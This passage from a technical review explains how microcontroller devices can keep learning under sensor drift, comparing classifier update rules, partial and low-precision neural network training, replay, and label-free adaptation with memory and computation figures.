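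Prototypes suit gradual drift that moves whole classes, and a new class needs only one labelled sample to get its first prototype. Pavan and colleagues list a gesture classifier of this type that learns on the in-sensor processor with 8 kB of RAM. Memory use stays fixed with one prototype per class, but it grows if the method keeps adding prototypes for classes that form several groups.

### Nearest neighbours with a bounded store

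A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled samples. To classify an input, it finds the k most similar stored samples and takes a majority vote of their labels. It learns by writing each new sample to memory, which takes no multiplications. Without a limit the store keeps growing, so a device needs a rule for which samples to remove. The simplest rule is to overwrite the oldest sample.

Most of the computation happens during prediction instead of learning. A store of 300 samples takes 77 kB, and comparing an input with all of them takes 19,200 multiplications, 50 times as many as a linear classifier needs for a prediction. A store of 2,900 samples, the best window for slow drift in the previous section's example, would take 742 kB, which is more RAM than any Cortex-M device listed by Pavan and colleagues has.

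Each stored sample has a full vote until the device overwrites it, so its influence ends all at once. If most incoming samples are of one gas, they replace the stored samples of other gases. Reserving space for 50 samples of each gas prevents this, but the samples of a rare gas may then be very old.

A nearest-neighbour classifier can represent boundaries of any shape with its stored samples. It adapts to an abrupt change without special treatment once new samples fill the store, but until then, old samples with outdated labels still affect its predictions. Disabato and Roveri combined a nearest-neighbour classifier with a change detector that triggers the removal of old samples.

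### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function network measures how close an input is to a set of centres. Hidden unit j has a centre c_j and a width s_j, and its output is

h_j = exp(−‖x − c_j‖² / (2s_j²))

The output of each unit is 1 at the unit's centre and falls towards zero with distance. Each class score is a weighted sum of these outputs. If the centres and widths stay fixed, only this last linear layer learns, using either of the rules for linear models.

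With 32 units there are 192 output weights, which take 0.8 kB. The fixed centres and widths take 8.3 kB of flash. A prediction needs about 2,300 multiplications and 32 exponentials. A gradient step on the output weights needs about 200 more multiplications and no backpropagation through the hidden layer.

An update mainly affects units near the sample, because the others have outputs close to zero. Learning about high concentrations therefore leaves what the classifier learned about low concentrations almost intact. This works well for changes that affect only part of the input range and for recurring conditions that occupy separate regions, but poorly for drift beyond the original range. At three widths from its centre, a unit's output is only 0.011. If ageing moves the readings that far from every centre, all scores approach zero and the weights hardly change. The device then has to move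 the centres, which requires keeping them in RAM, or add new ones, which takes more memory.

The survey by Pavan and colleagues includes two works on sensor calibration under continuing drift, and both use networks of this kind. One compensates for temperature effects in a motion sensor and runs on the 8 kB in-sensor processor. The other corrects a pressure sensor using occasional reference measurements. Both tasks have few inputs, so a small number of centres can cover the range, but covering a 64-dimensional space evenly would take far too many.

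### Hoeffding trees

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, and each result determines the next comparison until the sample reaches a leaf. The leaf predicts a class, such as the most common one among the training samples that reached it. Conventional training methods choose each comparison by searching all the data, while a Hoeffding tree grows from a stream. According to *A Flexible HLS Hoeffding Tree Implementation for Runtime Learning on FPGA* (2021), a Hoeffding tree stores only statistics about the samples, unlike older incremental trees that keep the samples themselves.

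*Hard-ODT* (2020) describes a compact version that stores a mean and a variance for each feature and class. With 64 features and six classes, each leaf stores 768 numbers, or 3.1 kB, which is twice the size of the whole linear classifier. A tree with ten leaves takes about 31 kB.

For each sample, the tree learns as follows:

1. Follow the comparisons to a leaf.
2. Update the mean and variance of all 64 features for the sample's class (about 130 multiplications).
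3. After a set number of samples at the leaf, called the grace period and often 200, estimate for every feature how well a split on it would separate the classes.
4. If the best feature beats the second best by a sufficient margin, replace the leaf with a comparison on that feature and two new, empty leaves.

The margin comes from the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far the average of n independent observations is likely to be from the true mean. Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026), in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, give it as

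ε = √(R² · ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here R is the range of the quality measure and δ is the accepted probability of error. If the observed lead exceeds ε, the leading feature is truly the best with probability about 1 − δ. The guarantee is approximate because the usual quality measures are not simple averages.

A common measure of a feature's usefulness is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the class, in bits. With six classes, its range is R = log₂ 6 = 2.58. At an error probability of δ = 0.0000001, a frequent choice, the margin ε is about 7.34/√n, where n is the number of samples at the leaf. If the best feature leads the second best by 0.2 bits, the tree can split after about 1,350 samples at the leaf. A lead of 0.1 bits requires about 5,400, which would take more than three months to collect at 50 labelled samples a day. If two features are equally good, the lead never becomes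 large enough, so the tree also splits once ε falls below a tie threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, that takes about 21,500 samples.

Before the leaf splits, it can use its means and variances to classify samples with naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. Assis and colleagues note that trees with such leaves can outperform a plain tree early in a stream.

The split checks take much more computation than the other steps. With ten candidate thresholds per feature, one check evaluates 3,840 combinations of feature, threshold and class. *Hoeffding Trees with nmin adaptation* (García-Martín, Lavesson and colleagues, 2018) adjusted the interval between checks to the data, which reduced energy use by up to 27% but slightly lowered accuracy on some datasets.

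### How adaptive trees and forests replace outdated branches

A plain Hoeffding tree never removes a split, and its leaf statistics give old and new samples equal weight. It can respond to drift only by growing further below outdated splits. Several variants can revise the tree.

The Extremely Fast Decision Tree splits as soon as the best feature is reliably better than no split. If the best two features have gains of 0.5 and 0.4 bits, it can split at the second check, after 400 samples, while the ordinary tree needs 5,400. It later rechecks its splits, every 2,000 samples by default, and replaces a branch if another feature has become better by more than ε. This requires statistics at the inner nodes too, so a tree with ten leaves needs about 58 kB instead of 31 kB. Buschjäger and colleagues do not count it as designed for drift. Its statistics still include all past samples, so an outdated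 split can remain for a long time.

The adaptive Hoeffding tree also monitors its nodes for change. It keeps a variable-length window of recent data and tests whether the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain (Yuan, Sun and Shasha, 2022, *Forgetful Forests*). When a branch becomes less accurate, the tree grows an alternative from new samples and switches to it once it performs better, keeping the rest of the tree.

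An adaptive random forest replaces whole trees when the data changes. It combines the votes of many Hoeffding trees, each of which considers only a random subset of features at every split. Each tree has two change detectors. When the more sensitive one gives a warning, the forest starts training a new tree in the background. If the second detector confirms the change, the new tree replaces the old one, having already learned from the samples since the warning. A false warning uses extra memory and computation but doesn't change the predictions.

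Change detectors can also trigger leaf splits. Assis and colleagues built trees that split a leaf when either the Hoeffding test passes or a detector finds a change in the leaf's errors or class mix. In forests and similar ensembles on real data, the better version beat ordinary Hoeffding trees in 75% of cases. The gains were largest with many classes and near zero with two. Trees that relied on detectors alone won in only 38 to 42% of cases. The experiments used 100 trees on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Even with a single leaf each, 100 trees would take 307 kB if each kept statistics on all 64 features.

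Yuan and colleagues instead keep recent samples and use them to rebuild branches whose best split has changed. The number of samples kept depends on how far the tree's accuracy exceeds random guessing. If that margin halves, the tree keeps only about 18% of its old samples plus some of the new batch. If the margin disappears, it discards all the old ones. Like a neighbour store, the tree then has a flexible window but needs memory to hold the samples.

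Replacing branches suits abrupt changes, especially those that affect only some inputs. Smooth drift is harder for trees. When a sensor's readings rise slightly each day, the best threshold moves continuously, but a tree can only replace one fixed threshold with another after enough evidence has built up. Trees can also grow over a stream, and in tests by Buschjäger and colleagues, ordinary Hoeffding trees grew by a median factor of 7.37.

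### The rules side by side

The table uses the example with 64 features and six classes. The RAM figures exclude fixed weights and centres stored in flash. The update counts are for a device that has just made a prediction for the same sample.

| Rule | RAM | Multiplications per prediction | Multiplications per update | How old samples fade | Drift it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, gradient descent | 1.5 kB | 384 | 390 | Only in directions where new inputs vary | Gradual, with flat boundaries |
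| Recursive least squares | 18 kB | 384 | 12,800 | By the factor λ per sample | Gradual, with correlated features |
| OS-ELM with forgetting, 64 hidden nodes | 18 kB | 4,480 | 12,800 | By the factor λ per sample | Gradual, with curved boundaries |
| Prototypes | 1.5 kB | 384 | 64 | By the factor 1 − a per sample of the same class | Gradual shifts of whole classes; new classes |
| Nearest neighbours, 300 samples | 77 kB | 19,200 | 0 | All at once, when overwritten | Abrupt, with irregular boundaries |
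| Radial basis functions, 32 fixed centres | 0.8 kB | 2,300 | 200 | Mainly near new samples | Local changes within the original range |
| Hoeffding tree, 10 leaves | 31 kB | Almost none | 130, plus split checks | Not at all | None by design |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree, 10 leaves | Over 31 kB | Almost none | Over 130, plus split checks | When a new branch replaces an old one | Abrupt, in part of the input range |

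## How can a neural network be updated within a microcontroller's limits?

The classifiers in the previous section cannot change how their 64 features are computed. In a neural network, the earlier layers compute the features from raw data, and training can change those layers too. The network can then adapt to drift that makes its existing features less useful, but training needs far more memory than prediction.

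### Counting the memory

Suppose an array of 16 gas sensors records 128 time steps, and a small convolutional network turns each recording into 64 features and those features into scores for six gases. A convolutional layer in this network slides filters along the recording, each covering three time steps of every input channel. At each position, a filter multiplies the values it covers by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The layer then replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU.

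| Layer | Output size | Output values | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 128 × 16 | 2,048 | – |
| Convolution 1, 32 filters | 128 × 32 | 4,096 | 1,568 |
| Convolution 2, 64 filters, every second position | 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 6,208 |
| Convolution 3, 64 filters, every second position | 32 × 64 | 2,048 | 12,352 |
| Average over time | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Classifier | 6 | 6 | 390 |
| Total | | 12,358 | 20,518 |

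For a prediction, the device needs only the input and output of the current layer at any moment. The largest such pair has 8,192 values, or 33 kB at four bytes each. The weights take 82 kB but can stay in flash. Pavan, Ostrovan and colleagues (2024), in *TyBox*, a tool that generates learning code for microcontrollers, use this rule for the frozen layers. For layers that learn, they add up all the outputs instead, because of how training works:

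1. **Forward pass.** The network makes its prediction but keeps the outputs of all layers, known as activations (49 kB).
2. **Loss.** The device compares the predicted probabilities with the label, which gives an error for each class.
3. **Backward pass.** Working from the last layer to the first, each layer combines the error at its output with its stored input to get the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight. It also combines the error with its weights to get the error for the layer before. The gradients take 82 kB and the errors up to 33 kB.
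4. **Update.** The optimiser subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. Because the weights now change, they need 82 kB of RAM.

The total is 246 kB, more than seven times the RAM that prediction needs. A board with 256 kB of RAM would have almost nothing left for its firmware. Some optimisers need more memory. Momentum adds one number per weight, which raises the total to 328 kB. The popular optimiser Adam adds two, as Sugiura and Matsutani (2025) note in *ElasticZO*, which raises it to 410 kB. Even so, *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) describes an implementation of backpropagation with Adam on a microcontroller.

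Training also takes more computation than prediction. A prediction needs about 980,000 multiplications, and the backward pass adds 1.8 million. *TrainDeeploy* (2026) explains that each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, one for the weights and one for the error.

Training on eight samples at once would multiply the memory needed for activations by eight, to 395 kB. A device can instead process the samples one at a time and add up the gradients. If it updates after every sample, it can apply each layer's gradient immediately and reuse the memory that held it.

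### Training only the last layer

The least demanding option is to freeze everything except the classifier. TinyOL, an early system from 2021, put one trainable layer on top of a frozen network on an Arduino board. Training only the last layer takes 36 kB in the example, barely more than prediction, and uses the same update as a linear classifier. Recursive least squares or prototypes could also replace the last layer.

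However, a frozen feature extractor cannot correct features that have become uninformative. Suppose only one filter distinguishes ethanol from acetone, and sensor ageing pushes its output below zero for both gases. After ReLU the feature is zero for both, and no classifier that relies on it can tell them apart. If ageing only shifts the feature, the classifier can be updated to compensate.

*BioTrain* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared training only the last layer with training all layers on the GAP9, a parallel low-power chip. One network recognised tongue movements from the brain signals of five people, recorded in four sessions each. The researchers retrained it in each session with 30 passes over labelled data, so this was periodic recalibration rather than learning from each sample once. Without updates, accuracy across the sessions was 50%, no better than guessing. It rose to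 76% when only the last layer learned and 84% when all layers did. For a second network, which recognised 11 eye movements, the figures were 84%, 86.5% and 87%, so its original features had remained useful.

The network that reached 84% on brain signals also used a different form of normalisation, the step that rescales features to a standard range, so the extra layers may not account for the whole gain. With the original normalisation, training all layers gave only 79%. Results also varied widely between people.

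The new normalisation reduces memory use by working on one sample at a time. The original computes statistics across a batch, so all eight samples must be in memory together. The change cut peak memory from 5.4 MB to 0.67 MB, which made full training fit into the chip's 1.5 MB. Training only the last layer took 0.19 MB.

### Biases and selected weights

The gradient of a bias is the sum of the errors at the filter's output, so the device does not need to store the layer's input. It needs only one bit per value to record where ReLU produced a zero. In the example, training the classifier and all biases takes 38 kB of memory. The device must still propagate the errors back through the network, which requires about 790,000 multiplications.

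TinyTL introduced this approach in 2020 and also added small trainable layers beside the frozen ones. *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs* (Nadalini, Rusci and colleagues, 2025) cites a 12.9-fold memory saving over full training.

Updating the biases can correct some kinds of drift. If ageing adds a constant to each sensor's readings, it also adds a constant to each first-layer filter's output, which a new bias can cancel exactly except at the edges of the recording. But if some sensors lose sensitivity faster than others, the error depends on the readings, and the filters need new weights. Normalisation layers also have few parameters to update, and some methods adjust them without labels.

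A device can also update only some layers, or only the weights attached to some of a layer's input channels. In the example, training the classifier and all of convolution 3 takes 135 kB, or 61 kB with only a quarter of that layer's input channels.

*On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (2022) automated the choice of what to update. A network with 43 convolutional layers and five possible shares of each layer to update has about 10³⁰ combinations. Lin, Zhu and colleagues measured how much updating each layer on its own improved accuracy, assumed that the gains add up, and searched for the best combination within a memory limit. Training memory fell from 303 MB in PyTorch, the standard software, to 141 kB. Skipping gradients reduced memory by a factor of seven to nine, and updating each layer immediately reduced it by a further factor of two to three. Much of the remaining reduction came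 from replacing general-purpose software with compact code. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 72% for the method, compared with 60% for training only the last layer.

The best layers to update are sometimes earlier in the network. Nadalini and colleagues trained a network on the GAP9 to estimate distances from camera images. Updating only the first of its three decoder blocks reduced memory from about 2.6 MB to 1.2 MB, and accuracy on two public datasets was at most 2% lower than with full training. In a field test, a small depth sensor supplied labels for 3,000 images. Collecting the data and training took 18 minutes, and the typical error fell from 4.9 m to 0.6 m.

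A choice of trainable layers made before deployment can fail if drift later affects a frozen layer. In *On-Device Training of Fully Quantized Deep Neural Networks on Cortex-M Microcontrollers*, Deutel, Hannig and colleagues (2024) therefore choose which channels to update for each sample, selecting those with the largest errors. Letting the share of updated channels fall as low as 10% made the backward pass 6.6 times faster on average, with no loss of accuracy as long as the last layer used floating-point numbers. This saves time more than memory, because any trainable weight may need an update and must stay in RAM.

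*Efficient On-Device Learning in Resource-Constrained Systems* (Rüb, 2025) combines a similar method with selective data storage and models that grow when needed. On MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, this cut computation to 1% and memory to 22% at comparable accuracy.

### Training with low-precision numbers

Networks on microcontrollers often store each weight as an 8-bit integer multiplied by a shared scale, a technique called quantisation. Training entirely in 8 bits would reduce the example's memory from 246 kB to 62 kB. Deutel and colleagues keep the gradients in floating point, so the example would need 123 kB with their method.

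Low-precision weights make it harder to follow slow drift. If a weight can only change in steps of 0.01, updates of 0.002 round to zero, and the weight never moves even if they all point the same way. A larger learning rate avoids this but makes the model noisier. Stochastic rounding also avoids it by changing the weight by a full step with a probability of one in five, so the change is correct on average. *MicroQonv* (Facq, Ben-Ali and Sentieys, 2026) rounds its 4-bit gradients this way and also keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, which gives up part of the memory saving.

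Quantisation also distorts the size of the updates. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 becomes the integer 50, a hundred times larger, while its gradient becomes a hundred times smaller, so the update is 10,000 times too small relative to the weight. Lin and colleagues correct this by dividing the gradient by the square of the scale. With this correction, 8-bit training matched the accuracy of floating-point training in their experiments.

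Deutel and colleagues retrained the last five layers of a network on seven datasets. On the four with 9 to 13 classes, 8-bit training matched or exceeded the original accuracy. On the three with 36 to 102 classes, it was slightly less accurate than the original, but keeping the last layer in floating point made up the difference. Only two datasets, both of sensor signals, fit on all three of their Cortex-M boards. In separate tests that trained every layer of a smaller network, the accuracy of 8-bit training fell further below that of floating-point training.

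### Learning without a backward pass

Some chips have accelerators that can run a network but not train it. Forward-only methods work on such hardware by estimating the gradient from predictions alone:

1. Draw a random direction z, with one number per weight.
2. Move all weights slightly along z and compute the loss L₊.
3. Move them equally far in the opposite direction and compute L₋.
4. Restore the weights, then subtract a·g·z, where g = (L₊ − L₋)/(2ε), ε is the size of the test movement and a is the step size.

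The device can discard activations as soon as the next layer has used them. It can also regenerate the random numbers in z from a four-byte seed instead of storing them. In the example, this takes 115 kB of memory, mostly for the weights.

The disadvantage is that the estimate is noisy. With one random direction and 20,518 weights, its squared length is on average about 20,500 times that of the true gradient. A noisier estimate needs a smaller step size, so the network falls further behind the drift. Averaging over many directions reduces the noise but takes more forward passes.

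In *QScheduler*, Domingues do Amaral, Demaj and colleagues (2026) tested such a method with 8-bit numbers. In simulations on satellite images, they trained the last layer of a standard image network. With four directions per update, accuracy was 75% in floating point but only 29% in 8 bits, where the smallest possible test movement is a whole integer step. With 1,024 directions, accuracy was 91% in floating point and 86% in 8 bits. They also ran the method on an STM32N6, a microcontroller with an 8-bit accelerator, but have not yet measured its running time or energy use. An ordinary processor can calculate the exact gradient for a last layer with little computation, so the method would be more useful for earlier layers.

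Combining backpropagation with forward-only training is more promising. Sugiura and Matsutani train the last one or two layers by backpropagation and the rest with forward passes. This was 5 to 10% more accurate than using forward passes alone and used at most 1.7% more memory. However, they ran it on a small Linux computer, not a microcontroller.

The Forward-Forward algorithm trains each layer separately. As *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) explains, each layer learns to produce large outputs for real data and small ones for corrupted data. *FFR* (2026) notes that only the current layer's activations must stay in memory. *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection* (2025) finds that the algorithm needs about as much memory as backpropagation, but its analysis concerns fully connected layers, where weights and gradients far outnumber activations.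 The saving is larger in convolutional networks with long or high-resolution inputs.

The table compares the options for the example network. The multiplications are in addition to those for the prediction.

| What the device trains | RAM | Multiplications per update | Drift that causes problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 36 kB | About 400 | Features stop separating the classes |
| Last layer and all biases | 38 kB | 0.8 million | Sensors lose sensitivity unevenly |
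| Last layer and a quarter of convolution 3 | 61 kB | 0.1 million | Earlier layers lose information |
| All layers, 8-bit | 62–123 kB | 1.8 million | Very slow drift, if small updates round to zero |
| All layers, forward-only | 115 kB | 2 million per random direction | Fast drift, because the estimates are noisy |
| All layers, 32-bit | 246 kB | 1.8 million | The readings themselves lose the information |

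### Replay

Training more layers increases the risk of catastrophic forgetting, because a long run of samples from one gas then also changes the features the network uses to classify all gases. Replay counters this by mixing stored samples of all classes into the updates.

Raw recordings from the example take 8.2 kB each, so 200 of them need 1.6 MB. Latent replay instead stores the activations at some layer and trains only the layers after it. The earlier layers must stay frozen so that the stored activations still match what the network computes. Storing the 64 features takes 256 bytes per sample, or 51 kB for 200, but then only the classifier can be trained. Training convolution 3 as well requires storing the output of convolution 2, which takes 16 kB per sample, twice as much as the raw recording. Latent replay therefore saves memory only when the stored layer's output is smaller than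 the raw input.

Lower precision shrinks the buffer further. Facq and colleagues use 4-bit numbers in blocks of 16 that share an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.5 bits per number. Their method improved the final accuracy of latent replay by 5.7 to 11% over earlier work. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) uses compressed features to teach an object detector new classes, but describes training entirely on the microcontroller as an open challenge because of the memory backpropagation needs.

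Under drift, replay can also preserve outdated knowledge. If ageing has shifted the readings for ethanol, training on old ethanol samples gives the network the wrong boundary. TyBox fills all remaining RAM with recent samples and overwrites the oldest first. Whenever a new label arrives, it trains the classifier once on the whole buffer. The buffer acts as a window, with the same tradeoff between noise and staleness.

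### Moving replay to the charger

Training with replay can take megabytes of memory, but it can wait until the device is not in use. *Hypnos* (Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel, 2026) describes a system of the same name that moves this training to the charger, which has mains power and more memory. The network is MobileNetV3, an image classifier designed for small devices, with all layers up to the 15th permanently frozen.

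While the user wears the device, it processes each labelled image as follows:

1. The frozen layers compute the activations at layer 15, and the remaining layers turn them into a short vector z.
2. The prototype m of the image's class moves to (c·m + z)/(c + 1), where c is the number of earlier samples of that class. This needs no gradients.
3. The device compresses the activations from layer 15 and stores them.

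While the device charges, the charger adds these samples to a buffer of up to 7,000. The charger then trains the layers after the 15th by gradient descent on samples from the buffer and copies the updated layers back to the device.

The compression method, product quantisation, splits the activations at each of 49 image positions into 16 groups. It replaces each group with the one-byte index of the most similar entry in a codebook of 256 typical patterns. An image then takes 784 bytes, a fortieth of the 31.3 kB it needs as 32-bit numbers and a tenth of what it needs as 8-bit numbers. The full buffer shrinks from 219 MB with 32-bit numbers to 5.5 MB. Compression lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points.

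Guedes and colleagues tested the system on CORe50, a set of videos of 50 objects. After an initial batch, the images arrive in 390 batches of 300, and each batch shows one object in one setting. The table compares Hypnos with two versions of quantised latent replay, a 2021 system that trains entirely on the device.

| | Hypnos, 8-bit | Hypnos, 16-bit | Latent replay, accurate version | Latent replay, fast version |
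|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.6% | 81.6% | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| Time per sample on the device | 7.79 s | 10.54 s | 8.4 s | 0.073 s |
| Replay buffer | 5.48 MB, in the charger | 5.48 MB, in the charger | 98.3 MB | 3 MB |
| Gradient steps in total | 741,000 | 741,000 | 2.8 million | 2.8 million |
| Operations per sample in each step | 0.34 billion | 0.34 billion | 7.7 billion | 0.005 billion |

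The 8-bit version of Hypnos is 3.4 points more accurate than the better version of latent replay. It also takes 3.8 times fewer gradient steps, and each step needs 22 times less computation. Part of the advantage may come from Hypnos's newer network, since the latent replay system used MobileNetV1. But when Guedes and colleagues ran both methods on the same network, Hypnos was at least as accurate wherever they placed the boundary between frozen and trainable layers.

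The speed advantage over the accurate version is less clear. With 8-bit numbers, each sample takes 7.79 seconds on the device, and the charger adds 1.47 seconds, for a total of about 9.3 seconds. Nearly all of the time on the device goes into running the network, so a faster update rule would hardly help.

Neither version of Hypnos exists as a finished chip. The 8-bit version ran on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and the times are estimates for a planned 375 MHz chip. That chip would need 4.35 MB of on-chip memory, far more than the Cortex-M microcontrollers in the earlier table have.

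CORe50 tests whether a system can learn new objects and settings while remembering old ones, but not whether it can adapt as a sensor ages. Hypnos updates its prototypes with a plain average, whose step size shrinks as samples accumulate, and this fails under gradual drift. A constant step size and a replay buffer weighted towards recent samples would work better in that case.

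## What can the device learn when nobody supplies labels?

The update rules described so far need the correct label for each sample, preferably soon after the prediction, but deployed devices rarely receive labels. In *Classification of Evolving Data Streams with Infinitely Delayed Labels*, Souza, Silva and colleagues (2015) observed that most classifiers for data streams assume labels arrive immediately, although in many applications labels cost too much or depend on an expert.

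Researchers call the time between an input and its label verification latency. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) treats a label that never arrives as one with infinite latency. According to the survey, streams whose labels are both late and incomplete are the least studied.

### User corrections

A user can correct the device, but labelling takes time and people make mistakes. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 experiment in which people choosing among 50 classes took 11.7 seconds per label and got 12.7% of them wrong. A yes-or-no comparison took 1.6 seconds and had an error rate of 0.8%.

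Random label errors mostly add noise. Suppose the sensor reads about 10 units in ethanol and 14 in acetone, and the device keeps one running mean per gas. If users swap 10% of the labels in both directions, the means settle at 10.4 and 13.6, and the boundary stays at 12. But the readings labelled as ethanol scatter more widely, so the best step size falls from 0.016 to 0.012 and the typical error of each mean rises from 0.11 to 0.15 units. One-sided errors also move the boundary, to about 12.2 if users label a tenth of the acetone samples as ethanol.

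Users may correct only the mistakes they notice, which gives the device a biased sample. The ethanol readings that the classifier mistakes for acetone average 12.4 units, so a running mean updated only with corrected readings would move away from the true value of 10.

Yes-or-no answers are easier to give than full labels but less informative. "Yes" confirms the label, while "no" leaves five possible gases out of six. Lee and colleagues' method, BiTTA, uses yes-or-no answers for the images on which the model is least certain. It trains the model to make confirmed predictions more likely and rejected ones less likely. For the other images, it trains on the model's own prediction when it matches the average of several runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. BiTTA was 13.3 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on average, but the repeated runs and backpropagation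 use a lot of computing resources for a microcontroller.

### A second sensor or an enrolment routine

A second sensor can supply a label at almost the same moment as the input. In *Training on the Fly* (2024), a very small drone learned to estimate a person's position from camera images. Its training signal came from odometry, which measures movement. The distance the drone moved between two images can be used to check whether its two position estimates are consistent.

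This method achieved 93% of the improvement possible with true labels when both the drone's and the person's movements were measured perfectly. Realistic errors in the drone's odometry reduced the figure to 85%. It was at most 50% with only the onboard sensors, which do not measure the person's movement. In the later field test by Nadalini and colleagues, a depth sensor supplied the distances directly. Both tasks estimate quantities rather than choose between classes. A constant error in the second sensor would pass into the model, and no step size can average it out.

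During enrolment, the user provides a few known examples, such as three recordings of a wake word. These labels are available immediately and are usually correct, but the examples reflect only the conditions on that day. In the gas example, a mean of three readings is typically off by about 0.6 units at enrolment, and ageing adds to the error.

Rusci, Paci and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Learning for Personalized Keyword Spotting on Ultra-Low-Power Audio Sensors*, used enrolment recordings and the model's own predictions to label new audio. The device averages the features of three recordings into a prototype and measures the distance between new audio and that prototype. If the distance is below a lower threshold, the device stores the audio as an example of the keyword. If the distance is above an upper threshold, it stores the audio as a counterexample. It assigns no label to audio between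 the two thresholds. The device later retrains the whole feature extractor on the stored audio.

The method raised accuracy by up to 19.2% on public data. Labelling used 6.1 to 8.2 mW on the GAP9 chip, but the figures for training are only estimates. The method adapts to a new environment but would have trouble with long-term drift between retraining sessions. If the keyword's features drifted past the lower threshold, the device would stop collecting examples of the keyword, and if they drifted past the upper threshold, it would store recordings of the keyword as counterexamples.

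### Delayed outcomes

Sometimes the label arrives later, as when a laboratory analyses a gas sample. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such delays on image classifiers. On a stream of 39 million photos, processed in steps of 128, accuracy was 20.2% with immediate labels, 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps and 11.7% with a delay of 100. On a dataset of landmarks, nearly all of the drop in accuracy occurred within the first 10 steps of delay.

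Botos and colleagues then tried to use the unlabelled photos that arrived before their labels. With equal computing budgets, neither pseudo-labels (the model's own predictions used as labels) nor test-time adaptation generally beat training only on the late labels. Newer test-time methods improve accuracy in models that have finished training, but the model here was still learning.

Replaying old labelled samples that resembled the newest unlabelled ones worked better. It recovered 87 to 100% of the loss on the landmarks, 16 to 33% on the large photo stream, and almost nothing on a small set of yearbook portraits whose appearance had changed over the decades. The approach depends on stored samples that resemble the new data and whose labels are still correct.

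Waiting for labels also takes memory, because the device has to keep each input until its label arrives. With 64 features of four bytes each, 1,000 waiting samples take 256 kB.

The device may also see outcomes only for certain predictions. If a technician checks a pipe only after an alarm, the device learns about false alarms but never about the leaks it missed. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, explain that test-then-train accuracy can then be biased too. Until a label arrives, they count the sample according to the model's predicted probabilities, for example as 0.8 ethanol and 0.2 acetone. In some real settings this gave a good estimate of how many samples of each class the model recognised, but it only partly corrected other measures. The correction depends on the predicted probabilities, which drift can make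 unreliable.

### The model's own predictions

Pseudo-labels need no human labelling and are available immediately, but they are wrong wherever the model is wrong. They work best when drift is slow and the classes are well separated. In the gas example, 97.7% of the pseudo-labels are correct at first. If the readings rise by 0.001 units per sample, each gas stays close to its own prototype, and the device can follow the ageing without any true labels. This requires both gases to keep appearing, and training on wrong pseudo-labels can reinforce the model's errors until it collapses.

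Clustering is a common way to use such groups. Souza, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Data Stream Classification Guided by Clustering on Nonstationary Environments*, already proposed it for sensors and robots that never receive labels. At University College Cork, Kargar, Zorbas and colleagues (2025), in *Concept drift mitigation on resource-constrained IoT devices via self-learning*, brought the idea to a microcontroller. Their system uses MobileNetV2, a small image network, as a frozen feature extractor. A server trains it on labelled images and uses K-means clustering to find a typical feature vector, or centroid, for each class. The device then processes each new image as follows:

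1. The network computes the features x, and the device predicts the class of the nearest centroid c.
2. That centroid moves towards the image by the same rule as a class prototype, with step size a = 0.1/(n + 1), where n is the number of samples of that class so far.
3. A further constant limits sudden movements of the centroid.

The researchers tested the system on two datasets. The first has about 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs in 20 groups, with artificial noise, blur and colour changes that get stronger from group to group. The second, HALY.ID, has 3,899 insect images from a pear orchard, 1,777 of them showing a stink bug pest. Dust, rain and temperature changes affected the camera over the 2023 season. The researchers tried K-means on 1,280 features and on just two, taken from the network's last layer.

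| Average accuracy | Cats and dogs, 1,280 features | Cats and dogs, 2 features | Insects, 1,280 features | Insects, 2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own classifier | 78% | 77% | 64% | 67% |
| K-means, fixed centroids | 83% | 82% | 53% | 73% |
| K-means, updated centroids | 83% | 82% | 53% | 73% |

K-means improved accuracy by five to six points in three of the four cases. In the fourth, which used 1,280 features on the insects, it did worse than the network's own classifier because the two classes overlapped. Updating the centroids did not change any of these figures, so the gains came from replacing the classifier, not from learning on the device. The shrinking step size is a likely reason the updates had no effect. Even after 1,000 images of a class, the original centroid keeps nearly half its weight. A constant step size would follow drift better, but it would also give wrong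 pseudo-labels more influence.

On a board with an STM32H7 microcontroller, the model takes 610 KB of storage and 608 KB of peak memory, more than any Cortex-M device in the earlier table has. The network alone takes 442 ms and 499 mJ per image. Including the update, each image takes 565 ms and 612 mJ with two features, or 641 ms and 688 mJ with 1,280.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

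Test-time adaptation updates a model from unlabelled inputs without necessarily assigning labels to them. One form uses the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each feature x:

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance in the training data, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The device replaces μ and σ² with estimates from recent inputs. If ageing turns every x into kx + d, with k positive, the mean becomes kμ + d and the standard deviation becomes kσ. Then k and d cancel, so y is unchanged apart from the tiny effect of ε.

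The method also works without a neural network. A device can standardise 128 raw sensor readings with running means and variances that take 1 kB in total.

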